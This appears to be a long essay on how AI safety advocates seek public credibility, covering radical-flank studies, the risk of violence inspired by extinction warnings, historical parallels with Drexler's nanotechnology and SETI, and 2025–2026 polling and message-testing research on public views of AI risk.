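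Staying silent about damaging associations has worked poorly. Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk made the idea famous. After FTX collapsed, several leaders of effective altruism said little for more than a year, partly on legal advice. That advice may well have been good, since a careless statement could have cost a charity millions in court, but members had to learn from Time magazine what their leaders had been told about Bankman-Fried.

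Denying an association does more damage when anyone can check it. In March 2025 Wired quoted Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as saying she was no expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the term. Readers quickly pointed out that she is married to Holden Karnofsky, one of the movement's best-known figures, and that several of Anthropic's early investors and staff came from it. She may sincerely dislike the label, as many people do who agree with most of a movement's ideas. But her remark led people to mock the connection she had played down. She could have acknowledged the history and said where she and the company disagreed with the movement.

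### Radical flanks

Activists sometimes hope that extremists will make the rest of their movement look reasonable. Sociologists call these extremists the movement's "radical flank" and disagree about whether they help or harm the moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with Americans that tested this.

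In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. The researchers randomly varied whether the group wanted better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. They also varied its methods. Some people read that it held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held lawful demonstrations. People who had first read about the violent methods supported this moderate group slightly more, at 5.25 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.01. In the second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale when the other group damaged property and threw stones at cars.

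These effects are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment. In the first experiment, the radicals' violent methods cut their own support from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. Most of that gain came from contrast, since people who read about the radical group saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more.

This contrast came mostly from the radicals' methods rather than their aims. An animal rights group that wanted to abolish meat but held peaceful marches did not make the other group more popular. If the result holds for AI, MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt will not by itself win support for people who want safety tests, because MIRI pursues its extreme aim by writing books and meeting politicians.

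A study of real protests gives the experiments some support. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, stopped traffic by climbing gantries on the M25 motorway around London over the course of a week. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) used the polling company YouGov to survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown were more likely to have warmed to the charity, but not more likely to support climate policies. A United Nations climate conference took place at the same time, and people were not randomly assigned to hear about the protests, so this is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast between them.

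Other studies are less encouraging. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed invented newspaper articles about protests to 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one it only lowered support for the radicals. In six experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. By contrast, Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that Nylund and colleagues tested 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain and found that extreme tactics hurt the activists without reducing support for the wider movement. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* found that the group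 won a great deal of media attention but had only limited success beyond that.

These findings should give PauseAI little comfort. Participants read about two groups with different names and methods, one straight after the other, and nobody told them that the groups were secretly allied. Simpson and colleagues warn that if opponents persuade the public that the two are really one group, the benefit may shrink or even turn into harm. PauseAI's critics are trying to do that, and they have an easier job than critics of Friends of the Earth, which had been famous in Britain for half a century. The experiments also dealt with organised protest no more violent than stone-throwing, so they don't show what happens after an alleged attempt to kill someone.

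Moderates gain only if the public can tell them from the radicals, so the experiments support making differences over methods clear in public. Tolerating violent people in the hope of looking reasonable beside them has no support in the experiments. It would also be wrong, and it would give opponents real evidence of an alliance.

### When the attacker cites the central claim

Suppose a man attacks an AI executive because he believes the executive's company will kill everyone, a claim he learned from organisations that make it in books and on placards. The organisations can condemn him and prove he was never a member, but they still believe the claim he acted on. Transformer describes how such a man might see the attack on Altman. If superintelligence will kill everyone, burning down a house and an office could seem the lesser evil, like diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person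 instead of many.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman it was no surprise when people who keep hearing that extinction is imminent turn to extreme action. She agreed that Elmore had never advocated violence, but thought talk of doom could radicalise anxious young followers without any explicit call for it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He said the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. His example suggests that silencing peaceful groups could make violence more likely.

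Both of them may be partly right. Writings about the danger of superintelligence don't determine what a reader will do. The same claim can lead thousands of people to write to their representatives and one person to buy petrol for an attack. Concern about that danger helped inspire Altman to found OpenAI, so the same writings contributed to building the company and, if the prosecutors are right, to the attack on it.

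Transformer notes that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. This is only partly reassuring, because the harm from climate change is gradual and caused by millions of people, while warnings about superintelligence often concern a few named companies and the next few years. Opposition to abortion is a more worrying comparison. Many Americans sincerely believe that abortion clinics kill children, and nearly all of them reject violence, yet attackers murdered 11 people at or around clinics or in doctors' homes and churches between 1993 and 2015. The leading anti-abortion groups condemned the murders, no doubt sincerely, just as AI safety groups condemned the firebombing, but the killings continued.

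An organisation therefore has to say that its claim does not justify violence and explain why. One practical reason is that the enormous harm in the trolley argument counts in favour of an attack only if the attack makes that harm less likely, and killing one executive would not. His company would replace him, its rivals would carry on, and governments would probably treat the people asking for regulation as a threat. This argument is convincing, but it does not answer someone who thinks he has found a better target. The organisation also needs to say that attacking people would be wrong even if the attacker expected it to work, partly because people who feel sure that they alone can save the world are so often mistaken.

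Yudkowsky has made this harder to explain. In Time magazine in 2023, he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an airstrike. He has since said that he meant states enforcing an international treaty, and that individual violence would be useless as well as wrong. People who accept police force but not vigilantism should be able to see the difference, but a frightened 20-year-old may mainly notice that a writer he admires thinks some data centres are worth bombing.

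Advocates can also be careful about how certain they sound. A reader told that everyone will die has less reason to be patient than one told the chance is one in five, and most researchers who worry about extinction think it is less than certain. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack had made nonviolent organising more important because it gives people something else to do. That is plausible, though Moreno-Gama had found two such groups and apparently wanted neither. An organisation that stopped mentioning extinction would no longer risk inspiring someone like him, but the public would lose a warning it needs if the danger is real. Frightened readers could also still find the claim in a bestselling book.

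## What happened to earlier visionary technology movements?

The AI groups are still campaigning for credibility, so their history does not yet show how such a campaign ends. Two older movements faced similar ridicule, and there are now decades of results to examine. Nanotechnology became respectable, but the futurists who popularised it lost their place in the field. Astronomers who searched for extraterrestrial intelligence kept control of their subject but lost their public funding, and later regained a little of it.

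### Drexler's assemblers

As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, K. Eric Drexler worked with the physicist Gerard O'Neill, an advocate of space colonies. According to Distillations, they built a prototype device for launching material through space. In 1977 Drexler became interested in much smaller machines. Living cells contain ribosomes, which build proteins by joining smaller molecules in a set order. Drexler reasoned that engineers could design "assemblers" that would build almost anything in a similar way, including more assemblers.

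Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) promised that nanotechnology would bring great wealth, much longer lives and the settlement of space. It also warned that assemblers might copy themselves without limit and turn the living world into "gray goo". Drexler thought the technology was inevitable, so society had to prepare for it. In *The Visioneers*, the historian Patrick McCray calls people like O'Neill and Drexler "visioneers". Soft Machines' *New Dawn Fades?* explains that they have scientific credentials and make their case in technical terms.

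Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, and a note at the back of the book told readers how to contact it. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) traces the movement's later history through interviews, newsletters, news stories and congressional hearings. To reach scientists, the institute held conferences and awarded prizes named after the physicist Richard Feynman. Drexler presented a largely forgotten 1959 speech by Feynman, about arranging atoms one by one, as the origin of his own idea. Silicon Valley executives helped him set up a second institute to make small research grants, and a company called Zyvex set out to build an assembler. To politicians, he stressed clean manufacturing, which he described at a 1992 hearing chaired by Senator Al Gore. The institute also welcomed science fiction about nanotechnology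 because it spread the idea, though it gave scientists another reason to stay away.

By November 1998 this outreach seemed to have worked. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) described a Foresight conference attended by about 300 people, more than 120 of them from universities or government laboratories, with a Nobel laureate as the main speaker. Drexler gave an angry lunchtime speech insisting that nobody had found a sound technical criticism of his ideas, and the audience listened politely without arguing. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had spoken at two earlier conferences, said that Drexler was "now almost a bystander". Like the speakers at the Singularity Summit, the scientists made the event respectable without accepting its founder's views.

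Drexler's other interests did not help his credibility. He advised the cryonics organisation Alcor and told the same conference that the absence of cryonics from American health policy was a "national disgrace". The chemists also objected to his science, because they thought he had kept his original picture of tiny robots while everyone else was learning from experiments how molecules behave.

### How the scientists kept the word

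The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi, not Drexler, coined the word "nanotechnology", using it in 1974 for very precise machining. In 1987, a year after Drexler's book, Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered funding for nanotechnology, which it defined as manufacture and measurement at scales of 0.1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A chemist or physicist could do research that met this definition without changing topics or believing in assemblers. The Foresight Institute complained about the "broader, British meaning" but could not stop anyone from using it.

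Selin's *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) argues that extravagant promises gave nanotechnology the appeal and legitimacy that definitions based on size, though useful, lacked. Scientists made some of these promises themselves. Smalley told Congress in 1999 that a "golden new era" was about to begin, and a physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that researchers seeking federal money had hyped the subject "way beyond Drexler". They had a practical motive, because federal spending on medical research was rising quickly while spending on physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A science lobbyist recalled that nanotechnology was a way to get Congress excited about those subjects.

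President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, in a speech that quoted Feynman. US public funding for nanotechnology research grew tenfold over the next five years, but the Foresight Institute received none of it. Drexler was partly responsible, at least at first. He joked in 1998 that no agency had ever refused him a grant because he had never applied for one.

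Once the scientists had funding, Drexler's warnings threatened it. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had spoken at Foresight events, argued in *Wired* that nanotechnology and other new technologies might wipe out humanity. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of escaped nanomachines, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies. Scientists had recently seen public fear turn Europe against genetically modified food. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, said that researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe". This was boundary-work as Gieryn described it, but the scientists were now excluding people whose promises they had borrowed.

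They acknowledged some dangers, but directed attention away from gray goo and toward the possible toxicity of very small particles, which a laboratory could test. In April 2003, Peterson and Ray Kurzweil still had enough influence to testify at a congressional hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. But no futurists took part in the federal initiative's own workshop on the subject that December.

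Congress was also writing a law to increase nanotechnology funding, and an early version required a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's newer name for his idea, was feasible. The final version required only a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, something chemists had already achieved. The New Atlantis, which took Drexler's side, reported that an official of an industry group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The change did less damage than Drexler's supporters feared, because the National Research Council considered his proposals anyway in its 2006 review. The review concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems could do.

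### The exchange with Smalley

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men, which Chemical & Engineering News printed in December 2003. Smalley had argued two years earlier that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control each atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would move whole reactive molecules into position, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours, as they do in enzymes and ribosomes.

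Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that the enzymes we know work in water and cannot make steel, silicon or most other materials that modern technology needs. If Drexler wanted an assembler that worked without water, he would have to explain chemistry that nobody understood.

Drexler answered that he was describing a factory, not a living thing. Computers would control conveyors and mechanical arms, which would bring molecules together at the right place and angle and keep them away from everything else. He referred Smalley to the calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Smalley replied that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together they will react, but usually not as intended, and that Drexler could probably control very few reactions this way.

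Neither Smalley nor Drexler had an experiment that could settle their dispute. Smalley asked a good question about which reactions would work, and Drexler could answer only with calculations. Smalley then made a weak argument that Drexler, by failing to supply a working strategy, had implicitly agreed that the idea was impossible.

Much of the exchange was about who was entitled to judge. Smalley contrasted "real chemistry" with Drexler's "pretend world", while Drexler called the problem systems engineering, which would make chemists only some of the relevant experts. Smalley ended by describing a visit to schools near Houston, where nearly half of the 30 best student essays had assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Smalley had also written that Drexler's *Engines of Creation* got him started in nanotechnology.

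Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue in *Bounding an emerging technology* that the magazine, as well as the two scientists, was doing boundary-work in the exchange, and that it recruited both men to reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed positions. The format left no room for a chemist who might reasonably have thought that a few of Drexler's reactions would work but most would not. The Foresight Institute also used the conflict, claiming in its announcement, *Nobel Winner Smalley Responds to Drexler's Challenge*, that Smalley had failed to defend national policy.

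Drexler lost the struggle over the field, whether or not his chemistry was sound. In 2005 the Foresight Institute adopted a new mission, to ensure "the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology", and gave more attention to near-term uses. Peterson and Drexler had decided that they had to play down self-replication to be taken seriously. Drexler later worked on AI at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. As of 2026, nobody has built the kind of assembler he described.

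It is hard to say what scientists gained by excluding Drexler. The federal initiative began before most of the public attacks on him, so the attacks cannot explain how the field won its funding, though they may have helped protect that funding. Granqvist and Laurila found that the futurist picture persisted among the public despite the attacks, partly because scientists continued to promise a revolution. The new field was also fairly loose, since most nanoscale researchers still thought of themselves as chemists, physicists or biologists. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, argued that nanotechnology should not be considered a new scientific field.

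McCray views the visionaries more favorably. He told UC Santa Barbara that they help set "the boundaries of what might be possible", because other scientists either push back or go to see what they can do (Smalley did both).

### The search for extraterrestrial intelligence

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) began with better credentials. *Searches for Technosignatures* (2019) dates its modern form to about 1960, when physicists published proposals to look for radio signals, laser light, waste heat or artifacts from other civilisations. By the 1970s NASA was considering a large radio search. But politicians found the subject easy to mock. In 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave NASA's programme one of his "Golden Fleece" awards for wasting public money, and three years later he persuaded Congress to stop funding it. Funding resumed after the astronomer Carl Sagan talked him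 out of his opposition.

*Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) recounts how NASA then tried to avoid attention. By the time its search for extraterrestrial intelligence started in October 1992, the programme had a duller name, the High Resolution Microwave Survey. It cost about 0.1% of NASA's roughly $15 billion budget. Veggeberg's *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* reports that congressional staff still said it suffered from a "giggle factor", because members of Congress could easily get into the newspapers by linking it to flying saucers and little green men.

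The new name protected NASA's SETI programme for about a year. In 1993, according to KQED, Senator Richard Bryan told NASA's head that something in the agency's budget did not pass "the smell test". Bryan's last-minute amendment ended the programme. Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again* quotes his hope that the amendment would end "Martian hunting season at the taxpayer's expense". NASA came to understand that reviving SETI could put its whole budget at risk, and it gave the field very little funding for years afterwards.

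The astronomers turned to private donors, who kept the search going, but their funding was not always steady. In Newsroom Panama's *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a founder of the SETI Institute recalled a temporary shutdown when the money ran out. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner promised $100 million over ten years for a new search, Breakthrough Listen. Private money could also give the government an excuse not to fund SETI. NASA's astrobiology plan of that year described traditional SETI as "well-funded by private sources", which *SETI is Part of Astrobiology* (2018) disputed. The paper pointed out that astronomers had explored only a tiny fraction of the possible radio signals, and that private giving does not measure scientific merit.

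Astronomers also had to distinguish their work from belief in UFOs. They look for signals that a second telescope can check, and in 1989 leading SETI researchers adopted principles asking anyone who thought they had found one to seek independent confirmation before announcing it. People who report UFOs usually cannot offer a comparable test. This distinction helped SETI researchers publish in ordinary journals, but it did not stop the jokes. Twenty-five years after Bryan's amendment, *SETI is Part of Astrobiology* still listed confusion with "ufology" among the likely reasons for NASA's neglect of SETI.

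The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) became easier to justify to NASA when it was described as a search for "technosignatures". Astrobiologists already looked for biosignatures, which are signs of life such as gases that living things produce, and technosignatures are likewise signs of technology. A funder willing to support the search for alien microbes has little reason to exclude the search for alien radio signals. In Science News' *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter*, the astronomer recalled that NASA's science chief, Alan Stern, added the term to a call for proposals. She also credited Representative Lamar Smith with helping to remove an explicit ban on SETI from the National Science Foundation's rules. By 2018, draft bills in Congress included money for technosignature research, according to *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2019).

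Astronomers had meanwhile discovered thousands of planets around other stars, which made the search seem less fanciful, whatever it was called. The recovery has also been small. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) counts 11 NASA grants for technosignatures between 1994 and 2024, worth about $4.2 million in total, less than a third of what the old programme cost in one year. In 2022 NASA restricted technosignature proposals in one of its main grant programmes to those that would chiefly advance the study of planets outside the solar system, which most SETI projects do not.

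### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Nanotechnology | SETI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did working products arrive? | Yes, but no assemblers | No confirmed signal | Yes, and they are increasingly general |
| Who controlled the money? | Mainly governments, advised by established scientists | Congress until 1993, then mostly private donors | Companies and their investors, with a few large donors behind much safety work |
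| Did the visionaries keep a place? | Mostly not | Yes | Some run companies, while others campaign against them |
| Did the original question survive? | Only at the edge of the field | Yes | Yes, and leading researchers now discuss it |

Early nanotechnology companies sold products such as sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers. These could succeed whether or not Drexler's molecular assemblers were possible, so executives had nothing to gain by defending him. AI products are harder to separate from the idea of an intelligence explosion. A system that writes software and helps with AI research is relevant evidence about whether one will happen, though not proof that it will. It also lets people check sceptical predictions within a few years, whereas Drexler and his critic Smalley had no machine to test.

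AI advocates could still see their research question replaced by a different one, as Drexler did. A bill substituted self-assembly for molecular manufacturing, and nobody had to refute molecular manufacturing first. A government could similarly fund "AI safety" and get research on making chatbots give fewer wrong answers, which would be useful but would not explain how to control a superintelligence.

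AI companies do not depend on a single public budget, so no senator could end their work as Senator Richard Bryan ended NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The nonprofits that study catastrophic risk are much more like the SETI Institute, because they rely on a few donors who care about an unusual question. Such donors can protect the research from ridicule, but a researcher who loses one may have no other source of funding.

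The nanotechnology and superintelligence movements differ most in the position of their visionaries. Drexler needed recognition from chemists who had their own laboratories, students and Nobel Prizes. In AI, some of the people who took superintelligence seriously early on, including DeepMind's Shane Legg, founded the leading laboratories, so an older profession can't exclude them. Yudkowsky's position is more like Drexler's. Researchers credit him with "recursive self-improvement", but the companies are still building the machines he wants to stop.

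These two precedents are too few to show how often visionary movements succeed. Excluding Drexler was not necessarily a scientific mistake, since Smalley may have been right about assemblers. SETI is also an imperfect model of success for anyone worried about AI. Its researchers wanted money and telescope time, and they could get both once enough people took them seriously. People who want to slow AI down need governments to restrain a rich industry, and a government can take their warnings seriously and still refuse.

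## What persuades the general public?

Elected governments find it harder to refuse a demand that many voters share, so people who want limits on AI follow the polls closely. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is provably safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for such limits, and so does the AI Policy Institute, which commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 70% of those voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

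People who agree with a survey statement may not think about the subject again for months. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that around 60% of people in this and other polls worried about losing control of AI. But people in the Seismic survey considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. According to Transformer, existential risk also ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a Seismic poll that year.

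Political scientists use "salience" for the importance people give an issue compared with others. A politician can safely ignore voters' support for a limit on AI if those voters vote based on food prices.

### One town, two polls

An invented example shows how the same people can give both impressions. In a town of 100 people, everyone scores three worries about AI from 0 to 10 and tells a pollster that a worry is serious if they gave it at least 6.

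| People | Jobs | Children | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 30 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 30 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 70 might tell a pollster that extinction is a serious worry, while all 100 rank it last among three worries. One newspaper could then correctly report that most of the town fears extinction, and another that nobody considers it the main problem.

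Rankings also don't show how worried people are. If everyone halved their worry scores, the ranking would stay the same, but nobody would call any of the worries serious. So a campaigner who sees extinction at the bottom of a list can't tell whether people are indifferent to it or just worry more about other things.

Experts' answers also depend on the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when they chose their three top concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity. Part of the gap may be due to differences in who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field.

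People can also believe something alarming without worrying about it much. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* compares older polls in which 44% of people thought AI was at least somewhat likely to lead to human extinction, but 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI risks. Some respondents may have been estimating the likelihood of something they had never considered.

People mean different things when they say they don't trust AI to be "safe". Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which polled more than 10,000 Americans, found that two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. In their own words, they mainly blamed inaccurate information, malicious users and a lack of control and regulation. An advocate who counts all of these people as worried about superintelligence would include many who had only seen a chatbot give false information.

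### The polls of 2026

Pollsters who don't campaign on AI also found Americans uneasy about it in 2026. NBC News questioned 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March. According to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), 57% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite. 46% had negative feelings about AI and 26% had positive ones.

*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that 43% of the 1,001 registered voters Fox News questioned in April had a favourable opinion of AI and 54% an unfavourable one. These voters seemed friendlier to AI than those in NBC's poll, but opinion probably did not warm that much in the seven weeks between the polls. Only 3% of Fox's voters took neither side, compared with 28% of NBC's, so Fox probably got an answer from many people whom NBC counted as neutral or unsure.

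Fox News had asked a more relevant question at the start of March. *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that 52% of 1,004 registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, while 47% were not very or not at all concerned. Supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement were among the most worried, at 61%. Yet 57% of MAGA Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI in the April poll. Some people evidently like AI but fear where it is going, and campaigners who divide voters into supporters and opponents of AI could overlook them.

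On 7 September, NBC News (2026) published a much larger poll, of more than 7,000 adults, in which 70% said they were more worried than excited about AI. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic the next day, and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace later that week. Most Americans were therefore already more worried than excited before the best-known warnings of September.

Public opinion does not seem to have changed much after those warnings. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on 8 October a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow. In January, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), about 60% of registered voters had said that the use of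 AI was moving too quickly. The difference of about four points could easily be chance, and the polls differed in their questions and in the groups surveyed. To measure the effect of the warnings, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before and after them.

About eight in ten people in the October poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was job losses, told the Associated Press that he could already picture self-driving trucks running day and night. In Fox's January poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly.

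### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics think talk of extinction takes attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Individual readers might care less about biased hiring software after reading about the end of the world. Newspapers, funders and regulators could also give current harms less of their limited space, money and time.

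*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested how headlines about AI affect readers, using three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Some people saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

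The extinction headlines alarmed people a little. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale among 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, and by 0.25 points among 4,800 Americans in the third. Concern about what AI could do in the present also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller rise could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

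One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, with 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so the result was probably a fluke. Hoes described the findings cautiously for the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

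*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, draws a less careful conclusion from the experiments, saying that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The post is right that different worries about AI tend to go together. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025, people who thought AI posed a significant danger were also more likely to agree with a statement that put present ethical problems ahead of speculation. Much of the public seems to hold both positions, though activists may treat them as rivals.

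*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's study doesn't settle questions of funding, expertise and regulatory attention. A ministry official who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on hiring software, even if she worries about both. The paper also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

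Critics still have to show that talk of extinction caused the neglect of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk increased investment in AI and so distracted from those harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rush to build more AI then made people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promising to regulate themselves. A researcher could test the claim more directly by comparing the number of hearings, grants and news stories about present harms before and after the extinction statement of May 2023.

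Hoes and Gilardi also found that participants thought existential disasters much less likely than present harms, but roughly equal to them in impact if they happened. Most people already know that extinction would be bad, so those who warn of it need to give them a reason to think it might happen rather than dwell on how terrible it would be.

### Which messages work?

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should mostly talk about subjects other than superintelligence. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling,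 stops people from giving every message a high score.

The argument about jobs performed best, the one about children also did well, and the one about existential risk came last. The abstract says that existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, but in the results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Like the ranking in the imaginary town, the test shows only which messages people preferred, and even the message in last place might have persuaded them. No one checked whether people who chose a message about jobs went on to sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain. John Sherman, the broadcaster whom the Center for AI Safety dismissed, told Transformer that people need less persuading about superintelligence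 than about their own ability to make a difference.

Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning people chose its other messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst. A better message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too.

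Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These reasons are plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly for AI. The extinction headlines made Hoes and Gilardi's readers slightly more worried, whereas the first reason might suggest that readers would reject them outright. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. found that people can worry about AI without feeling personally threatened. In his study of 16 concerns, 55% of Americans were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. The top concerns were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

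Some critics blame human-like descriptions of AI for public fears. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Some read that nobody understands how language models "think", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them" in a text kept otherwise as similar as possible. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. The opinions of a separate group of 97 people did change after they read articles comparing AI's dangers with nuclear weapons. The claims a text makes about AI therefore seem to matter more than whether its verbs make the machine sound human.

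Studies of extinction warnings have used anything from headlines to an evening event:

| Study | What people read or heard | Who took part | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines with short opening texts | 3,000 and 4,800 Americans, in separate experiments | AI's capability to cause existential disaster rated 0.25 to 0.28 points higher out of five |
| Wilson | A three-minute article on superintelligence | Readers in a pilot study | 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned |
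| Hou and colleagues | Excerpts from three articles on AI's dangers | 97 Americans | Views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing changed, but views on job replacement did not |
| Kestin and Soares | About an hour of talk, discussion and questions | 89 people at a public event | Average estimate of the risk rose by about 6 percentage points |

This table can't show whether longer messages work better, because the studies used different questions and audiences. Wilson's readers also rated for themselves how much the article had changed them, and people may say out of politeness that an article impressed them.

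The event in the last row was a talk at Harvard University in March 2026 by Nate Soares, MIRI's president, about a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% after it, though 61% of the audience did not change their answer. The abstract gives medians of 50% and 70%, which makes the change sound much larger. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so a few of them moving up a range could shift the median by 20 points.

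People who knew little about the subject raised their estimates most, by an average of 12 points, and none lowered theirs. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. The talk may have persuaded newcomers because the argument was new to them, or because they had not yet heard the best objections. Soares co-authored the study, there was no comparison group, and people who choose to attend a talk about the end of the world are not typical. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%.

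Counterarguments can undo much of the effect of arguments that AI poses an existential risk. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people. Their estimates of the risk rose by an average of 1.3% when they read only the arguments, but when they also read counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, which suggests that many had no firm opinion beforehand.

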